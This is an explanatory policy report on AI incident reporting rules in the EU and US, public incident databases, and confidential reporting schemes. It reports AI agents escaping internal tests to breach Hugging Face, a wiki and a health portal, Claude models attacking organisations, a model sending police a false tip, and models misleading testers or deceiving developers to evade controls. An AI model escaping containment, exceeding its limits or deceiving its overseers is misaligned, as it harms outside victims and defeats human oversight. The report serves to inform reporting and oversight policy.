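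All these methods measure only failures that the tester already knows how to recognise. If nobody at a hospital has thought of mixed-up records, nobody will write a check for them. Another deployer's report could alert the hospital to this failure, even without statistics.

Suppose the mix-up happens only when two people in a task share a name, which is true of one task in 2,000, and that the model then confuses them one time in ten. The overall rate is still one in 20,000. But a hospital that knows shared names trigger the mix-up can write 30 test cases that include them and have a 96% chance of seeing the failure, about the same chance as it would get from 60,000 ordinary tasks.

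## What incident reporting laws catch and miss

If a hospital's AI system mixes up two patients' records once in 1,000 tasks, the hospital can't tell whether this was a fluke unless someone collects reports from many organisations. Governments could do this, and the EU and three US states now have laws requiring certain organisations to report AI failures. But these laws mostly cover the companies that build AI, not the organisations that use it, and most of the duties apply only after serious harm.

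### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit, or price life and health insurance, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the national body that polices product safety (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident happened.

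A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

The developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

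Developers can report only what they hear about, so Article 72 makes them collect data on how their systems perform after sale, partly from deployers. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system and pass relevant information back to the developer. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell both the developer and the authority without undue delay, even if nobody has been hurt. After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the developer immediately and then the authority. If it can't reach the developer, it takes over the developer's reporting duty.

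Some deployers legally count as developers too. The Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A European hospital that built its own model to predict which patients will deteriorate would therefore have a developer's duties as well as a deployer's.

Hospitals and banks get partial exemptions because other laws already make them or their suppliers report failures. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and device law covers injuries. Banks and insurers report major IT incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, an incident with a financial firm's AI system needs an extra report under the AI Act only if it involves fundamental rights,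 such as discriminatory loan approvals, so a model that refused loans at random would probably not need one.

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Companies could comment until 7 November, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*).

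### What Europe's delay changes

By then, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, had postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and health insurance now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Article 26 is among the postponed rules, so deployers do not yet have to monitor high-risk systems or report their risks under the AI Act. Article 73 is in a separate chapter, and its formal start date is still 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The most likely reading is that Article 73 is in force but applies to no systems until December 2027.

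Until then, deployers have only older reporting duties, such as those for medical devices, IT incidents at financial firms and personal data breaches. Those laws catch a stolen patient file or a failed payment system more easily than a model that gives bad answers.

Many systems may remain exempt after 2027, because the Act generally doesn't cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that buys a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't change it could use it for years without these duties. AI products change often, so the exemption may matter less than it seems, but that depends largely on what counts as a significant change.

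### Rules for the largest models

The EU did not postpone Article 55 of the Act, which covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

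The Act sets no reporting deadline in days. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

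California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with a very large amount of computing power. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

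- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", a category that starts at roughly 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

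Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California.

No US federal law does the same. In October 2026, NIST (which sets technical standards), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which deals with cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The practices include telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, and they "may also apply to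 deployers".

The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator had set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident.

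| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 26(5), mostly from December 2027 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Risk to health, safety or rights, or a serious incident | Without undue delay for a risk, immediately for a serious incident | Developer and national authority | None required |
| EU Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in the gravest cases | National authority, which informs the Commission | None required |
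| EU Article 55, in force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay, with set limits in the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
| California SB 53, in force | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
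| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | Yearly reports in New York |
| US federal guidance, voluntary | Companies training or testing advanced agents, possibly deployers | Control incident or near miss | None binding | Affected parties and federal agencies | Encouraged |

Several of these deadlines run from the day an organisation learns of an event, not the day it happens, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen in October.

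### The insurer's test

Before the agent went live, the hypothetical insurer found six drafts that wrongly refused water-damage claims. Even if it operated in Europe and the high-risk rules were already in force, it would have nothing to report, because the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims.

The result changes if the insurer sells health cover and its test finds that a pricing model overcharges disabled customers. Article 73 would still not apply, since no serious incident has happened. Article 26(5) probably would apply, because the insurer has reason to think that using the model as instructed may violate people's rights. It would have to tell the developer and the authority, and keep the model out of use.

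This reading has two weak points. If the fault arose because the insurer ignored the developer's instructions, the duty may not apply, since it covers systems used as instructed. And if the insurer finds and repairs the fault before launch, it could argue that the system was never used, so there was nothing to report. The authority would then not learn of the fault, even though other insurers might be about to launch the same model.

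Article 26(5) is nevertheless the only binding rule in the table that could require a deployer to report a failure it found in a test. The EU postponed it along with other rules.

In the United States, the three state laws don't apply to the insurer because it doesn't build frontier models. The federal guidance might apply to it as a deployer, but its finding is neither a control incident nor a near miss, because the agent did what the insurer asked, but did it badly. If the agent had paid a claim without the required approval, that could be a control incident, since the guidance lists unauthorised financial transactions as an example. If the agent had paid because a claimant hid an instruction in an uploaded invoice, the payment would not count, because the guidance excludes actions directed by an adversary.

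The guidance therefore covers AI systems that exceed their authority. But many of the failures that hospitals and insurers find are ordinary mistakes by systems acting within their authority, such as a wrong drug dose in an approved template, which does not breach any control.

General US law adds few disclosure duties. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to make it public if the behaviour hasn't caused a data breach, harmed consumers, affected investors or triggered its sector's own rules. The article is about AI developers, but the insurer's test met none of these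 conditions either.

State insurance examiners could still ask about the test, but the insurer doesn't have to come to them.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known AI failure of 2026 also fits these laws poorly, even though it involved a frontier developer and an outside victim. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models. No human had directed them to leave the test environment. OpenAI published a technical report and let outside investigators examine the episode.

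California officials said that the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) traces the gap to Governor Gavin Newsom's decision to veto a broader bill, SB 1047, and later sign the narrower SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called that a mistake.

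OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). But New York and Illinois are about to use much the same threshold, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

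OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to, partly because they dispute whether the harm qualified. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably caused none of the other outcomes the Act lists. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but future ones may not be.

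The other dispute is whether the Act covered the model at all. The Next Web notes that the duties in Article 55 begin once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test and attacks real systems.

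Both readings are plausible. OpenAI meant to run a contained test, which fits the exemption, but the models acted in the real world, and it made no difference to Hugging Face that they were not for sale. If the exemption covers escapes, the EU's reporting rules are weakest for models still in testing, which are the ones developers understand least.

Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also described an investigation in October, covering both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

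On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly even if the reporting duty did not apply. The case may therefore not settle what developers must report.

The federal guidance covers the breach far better than any of these laws. Agents took uninstructed actions that broke the limits of their test, which meets the guidance's definition of a control incident. That definition applies whether or not the model was on sale, the episode began in a test, or anyone was injured. But the three agencies published the guidance in October, three months after OpenAI's disclosure, and no company has to follow it.

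Suppose a bank's agent, rather than OpenAI's, had broken into Hugging Face. SB 53 would place no duty on the bank, and Article 55 covers only the developer of the underlying model, who might never hear of the break-in. Hugging Face might have a clearer duty than the bank, because a company that suffers a breach must notify people if the attacker exposes their personal data, but most of the attacks that became public in 2026 did not expose any.

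### Reports that stop at the government

When a developer reports an incident under Article 73, the national authority must act within seven days and immediately inform the Commission. It may order a repair, and if the incident breached fundamental rights, it must tell the public bodies that protect them. But the article does not require anyone to tell the public or other deployers of the same system. A hospital in Portugal could keep using a system that a hospital in Poland had already reported as dangerous, unless the developer or an authority chose to warn it.

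GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, finds the same gap for general-purpose models. The EU does not require an independent investigation, and developers need not routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. According to the brief, the public has heard about recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, not through the reporting laws.

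The public can learn little about an incident even when a company reports it. After OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but The Next Web found that nobody had explained which duty it was filed under. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it isn't obvious that any reporting deadline applied.

Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary, without names, of reported incidents. The state's definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that the summary could list none even in a year of serious breakouts. Readers who don't know this could mistake an empty summary for good news.

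A report can also fail to reach anyone who would act on it. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached the Australian health system's statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. An official channel with a named recipient would have helped, and the US government is now trying to create one. Hoefer reports that the White House's task force on advanced AI has said developers must disclose incidents immediately and has put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the process.

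There are good reasons to keep the details of some reports confidential, at least for a while. A full account of how an agent broke into a company could help criminals do the same. But an authority could still publish a warning that names the type of system and the fault.

### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. Laws should cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers should preserve specified data, and it should be easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it, since the victim of an attack may otherwise not know whom to contact. Governments should pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan repairs, someone should check that they make them, and lessons should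 reach the whole industry.

These changes would have brought the Hugging Face breach clearly within the law. They would help less with the reporting of failures that deployers find, because the brief is about frontier developers. Even a near-miss duty that covered the insurer might not require it to report its six drafts, because a test on closed claims is arguably not a near miss. To collect such findings, a law has to be triggered by evidence of a risk, as Article 26(5) is, rather than by an event.

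*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. It suggests several uses for reports, including spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate losses. Private test findings would serve the first two uses well but would be less useful for estimating losses, because a test measures how often a system fails but not what the failures cost.

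Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, want reporting to extend beyond frontier developers. New York's law covers models based on the computing power and money used to train them. They argue that these are weak indicators of an agent's danger, which depends more on how independently it acts, what tools it has and where it is used. A small model with access to a hospital's prescriptions could do more harm than a much larger one that only answers questions.

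They also point to open-weight models, whose developers can't see how people use them. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A law that relies on developers' reports would miss such an attack, because only the people running the model or the worm's victims could report it.

Extending the duty to deployers raises the problem of how to divide the work, which neither proposal solves. If a hospital, its software vendor and the model's developer each learn part of what went wrong, they may file three incomplete reports or each leave it to the others. In the EU, the deployer tells the developer, who then reports. The US has not yet chosen an approach. After a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of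 developers, deployers and users as a topic for future work.

Matias and Zhang also write that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to prevent this. An incident report should therefore be based on records of what an agent did, not on the agent's own explanation. This strengthens the case for GovAI's proposal on preserving data, which would be as useful at a bank as at a frontier laboratory.

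### Cost, over-reporting and legal risk

The main practical objection to a wider duty is the number of reports it would produce. Suppose the insurer's agent is deployed with the fault uncorrected and drafts letters for 100,000 claims a year, with the same mix of policies as in the test. About 7,500 files would have a relevant endorsement, and the agent would get 1,500 of them wrong. If adjusters catch nine in ten of these errors, 150 wrong letters reach customers and the other 1,350 are near misses.

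Reporting all 1,350 near misses, at an hour each, would take most of one person's working year. The reports would all describe the same fault, and a regulator with few staff could easily miss a report of a more serious fault filed among them. New York City's hiring audits have shown that a regulator can have the documents and still overlook what is in them.

A better rule would require one report per fault, giving the number of failures and the number of files in which the fault could have occurred. The insurer could write that report in an afternoon, and the regulator could use it to calculate a failure rate. But this works only for faults that a deployer can recognise, so a hospital that sees a strange result once should still report it as a single case.

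The cost of reporting is also harder for small deployers to bear. A large bank already has staff who write to regulators, while a small rural hospital may not have anyone who tests its AI. Matias and Zhang want governments to build infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which would help deployers file a report but not investigate the incident. It would help more to make the first report short. Article 73 already lets developers submit an incomplete report and finish it later, and a law could let small deployers stop after the first report unless the authority asks for more.

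The hardest objection to answer is that a report could become evidence against the company that files it. According to act legal, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company about the regulator, but the company may still worry that claimants' lawyers will use the report against it.

The strength of GovAI's safe harbours would depend on what they protect companies from. If the regulator promised not to fine a company for what it reports, the company could still face private lawsuits. A ban on using reports in court would remove more of the risk, but customers with a valid claim might then struggle to prove it. One compromise would be to keep the report out of court but let courts see the underlying records, so that a company's legal position would be the same whether or not it reported.

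Even a generous safe harbour would not make an organisation look for faults, and a duty to report what it finds may discourage it from looking. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act partly avoids this by requiring deployers to monitor their systems as well as report risks. From December 2027, a bank that never checked its credit model could be in breach even if the model had no faults. It is less certain how much checking is required, because banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to financial firms.

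## What public incident records show

Most incident reports required by law go to governments, so anyone else who wants to know how often AI systems cause harm has to rely on records compiled from public sources. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are the best known. Both draw mainly on news reports, so they rarely include failures that a hospital or insurer found in its own tests.

### Two databases built from the news

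The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most contributors submit articles they come across, though some actively search for incidents. Human editors then group the reports about each event into one numbered incident. On 21 September 2026, the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed number 1697 as its newest incident.

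The database's contents also depend on what its editors choose to research. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo because Daniel Atherton, the roundup's editor, had seen reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

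The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* takes groups of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Earlier in the year, Mengesha and colleagues had counted 14,530, of which 5,312 were hazards.

The monitor's total is larger partly because it counts more loosely. Five of the nine entries dated 2 December that topped the list the next day recorded warnings, such as Elon Musk saying that AI could lead to human extinction. The software also processes articles in four-day windows, so it may count a lawsuit filed a month after an accident as a second incident.

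### Five filters

To enter a public database, an event has to pass five filters, which Mengesha and colleagues call detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and capture. Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim. Somebody has to notice that the refusal was wrong (detection) and realise that an AI system caused it (attribution). Somebody has to make a record that survives (recording). The record has to reach a person who reports it (disclosure), and the database has to pick up that report (capture). The event must also fit the database's definition of an incident.

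The hypothetical insurer's six faulty drafts pass the first three filters, because the testers noticed the errors, knew that the agent had made them and saved the results. They fail the disclosure filter because the insurer did not publish them. If it had, the AI Incident Database might have accepted them even though they harmed nobody, since it includes some entries based on safety tests of chatbots.

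Other deployers' failures stay out of public records because the deployers never detect them. A hospital that never tests its model for bias won't detect the bias, and a firm that stores its agent's logs without reading them won't detect the failures they record. Automated monitoring helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A duty to disclose would therefore make the insurer's finding public but wouldn't reveal the bias in the hospital's model.

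The filters also make some kinds of harm more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the United States, but not a credit model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton lists, 64 involve scams, political manipulation or sexual imagery, and five involve pricing, employment or profiling. Banks and insurers are more likely to find problems with pricing, employment or profiling in their own tests.

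### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

The number of incidents in a database is roughly the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harmful events recorded

If the incident count doubles, AI may have become twice as dangerous per use, people may be using it twice as much, or journalists may be reporting twice the share of its failures. If half of the harmful events that reach each of the five filters pass through it, only about 3% of all harmful events reach the database. If the share passing the disclosure filter then rises from 50% to 75%, the count rises by half even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

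The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share partly corrects for media attention, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

It is also unclear whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If the insurer's agent sends 150 wrongful refusals in a year, a database could reasonably record one incident or 150.

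Self-driving cars show why incident counts should be compared with how much a system is used. Mengesha and colleagues found that the US road safety regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4.

The mileage for 2025 is uncertain, because the researchers scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry (49% and 68%). The 2025 rate would be about 7.5 crashes per million miles if Waymo's share was 68% and about 4.4 if it was 49%. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds with either estimate.

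### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a general method for comparing two periods. The analyst first specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and what time period to cover. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately, using direct measurements where they exist, a combination of partial sources where they don't, and experts' judgement as a last resort. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

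The two trends together determine the category:

| Category | Exposure | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling |
| Unclassifiable | At least one trend is too uncertain to call | |

Comparing harm between two years can be more reliable than estimating the total. If a source misses 97% of harmful events in both years, the percentage change in its counts is still accurate. This works only if the share it misses stays the same, which is doubtful when media interest in AI is changing.

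The main case study concerns conversations in which US users seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, involved the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

The researchers could not answer this question from the databases. In the AI Incident Database, their software found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Each of the 2024 entries described one suicide. The 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few summarised problems affecting many users. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

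They therefore used a figure from OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to their estimate of weekly US users of all chatbots, which grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

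One estimate of harm uses OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It assumes a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year, as OpenAI released better models. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold while relevant conversations tripled. The share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, so the researchers classified the trend as Mitigating. They judged that their harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. A simulation with those margins gave Mitigating a 58.6% probability, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%.

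The classification depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the failure rate, so any error in the number of users cancels out when they divide harm by exposure. They applied OpenAI's measurement of its own models to every other company's chatbots, an assumption that became riskier as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. The 60% failure rate also probably overstates the harm, because it comes from conversations that OpenAI considered challenging.

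An average can also hide a group for whom things are getting worse. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and some teenagers prefer chatbots that play a character and tend to agree with the user. These chatbots have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so they barely affect the average. "Mitigating" also means only that the average conversation became safer, but the researchers estimate that there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

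The method could not classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a yearly report on data breaches, recorded 117 breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next. Over the same period, its total for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall at large firms to noise and to changes in the set of organisations that sent Verizon their data. No source recorded how many of the breaches involved AI.

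### What listed companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to tell investors about important events, so their filings might report AI failures that the news missed or describe known ones in more detail. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, published in October, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often incidents that were already public appeared in these filings. They registered their plan before making their final estimates, which left them less room to choose a method that gave a striking result.

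Researchers matched 307 incidents from 2019 onwards in the AI Incident Database, as it stood on 27 July 2026, to 21 US-listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events over the following 12 months.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
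| Only general language about the same type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Chincholikar and Chawla treat seven as the upper bound for meaningful disclosure, because they could not show that different people would classify the three legal cases the same way. To check for missed disclosures, they read in full every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found none.

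The general language covered both the type of technology and the type of harm involved in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the rest. The few incidents that did appear had mostly affected the company's accounts or led to formal legal action. They included incidents with reported costs of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business.

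None of this shows that a company broke a rule. No US rule specifically required companies to report AI incidents to investors during the period. US securities law generally requires disclosure of information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and many AI incidents don't meet that test. Chincholikar and Chawla rated the harm as limited in 215 of the 307 cases. Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the incidents, and an embarrassing chatbot answer may have no visible effect on the profits of companies that large. The companies may also have discussed some incidents on their websites or in calls with investors, which the study did not cover.

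Companies were not clearly more likely to disclose severe incidents than limited ones. They disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, but with so few disclosures the study had only a 23% chance of detecting even a threefold difference in disclosure rates.

The study started from the database, so it leaves out incidents that were never recorded there. It can't show how often companies inform investors about failures they found privately, and Chincholikar and Chawla say they can't determine from their design whether including such failures would raise or lower the disclosure rate. They also excluded 243 incidents because the organisations involved were private companies.

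The study provides particularly little evidence about organisations that only use AI, because the listed company was purely a deployer in 14 of the 307 incidents. Two of those 14 received a specific disclosure, a much higher rate than for the rest, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion about deployers.

### What deployers' records would add

Deployers could supply the exposure figures that Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate. In the earlier example, the insurer's agent handled 7,500 claims with a relevant endorsement in a year and got 1,500 wrong. If it handled 15,000 such claims the next year and got 1,800 wrong, errors would rise by a fifth, but the failure rate would fall from 20% to 12%. The insurer can get both figures from its own records, while a public database might contain one news story about the agent or none.

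Near misses would show whether the AI or the human check on it had changed. If overworked adjusters caught only eight in ten of the 1,500 faulty drafts instead of nine in ten, 300 wrong letters would reach customers instead of 150. Anyone who saw only the complaints would think the agent was making twice as many mistakes, when the number had not changed.

The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but few become public. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026) includes a near miss in which a clinician prevented a dialysis patient from receiving potentially inappropriate fluids after a reportedly AI-generated sepsis alert. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

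Deployers also see failures that are too ordinary to make the news. In one incident in the database, an AI tool that writes up medical appointments reportedly noted, falsely, that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The incident reached the database because it was strange enough for a broadcaster to report. A wrong dose or a missing allergy might be more common and more dangerous, but much less likely to be reported. A hospital could compare the tool's drafts with the notes doctors signed and count the corrections per thousand appointments.

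Deployers would benefit from each other's records too. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and found that compliance teams in financial firms relied on informally shared news links. Such a team may know much about its own firm's AI failures but learn about other firms' failures only when a journalist reports them.

Deployers' records also have gaps. An insurer knows which errors its adjusters caught but may never learn about the rest unless a customer complains. It also rarely finds out what happened to a customer who couldn't pay for repairs. News reports and lawsuits sometimes contain that information, so deployers' data would add to the public databases but could not replace them.

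## Confidential reporting to a shared collector

The hypothetical insurer has no legal duty to report its six wrongful refusals and little reason to publish them. It might still report them to a collector if the report took an hour to write and could not be used against it. Aviation and medicine have had such collectors for decades. Government and industry are now building channels for reporting AI failures, but few would suit this insurer.

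### From six drafts to a warning

The insurer's report should name the product and version, give the dates of the test and describe the fault well enough for someone else to reproduce it. It should also give both the number of failures (six) and the number of files with a relevant endorsement (30). It doesn't need to include any claim files.

The collector then removes anything that identifies the insurer or its customers. It may keep the contact details for a few weeks so that an analyst can ask questions, and then replace them with a code that lets analysts see whether two reports came from the same insurer.

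Removing the reporter's name may not be enough to hide who they are. If the vendor has only three customers, anyone who knows this has a one-in-three chance of guessing who reported. Reports about agents are especially revealing, because a full account of what an agent did can include its stored memory, its messages and a log of every tool it used. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked AI agent should contain. The experts' feedback included warnings that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A collector holding descriptions of unrepaired flaws at hundreds of banks would be an obvious target.

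Next, an analyst looks for similar reports. One insurer may write that its agent ignored an endorsement, another that it applied a deleted exclusion, and a third that it used old policy wording. A keyword search could miss the connection, but somebody who knows insurance would probably see it. A well-designed form also helps. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has changed its incident form partly to help analysts spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*).

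Finally, the collector tells the vendor about the fault and warns other insurers to check claims that involve an endorsement. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes incident reporting as one-way, typically from industry to an authority. Deployers would have little reason to contribute if the collector never sent anything back.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

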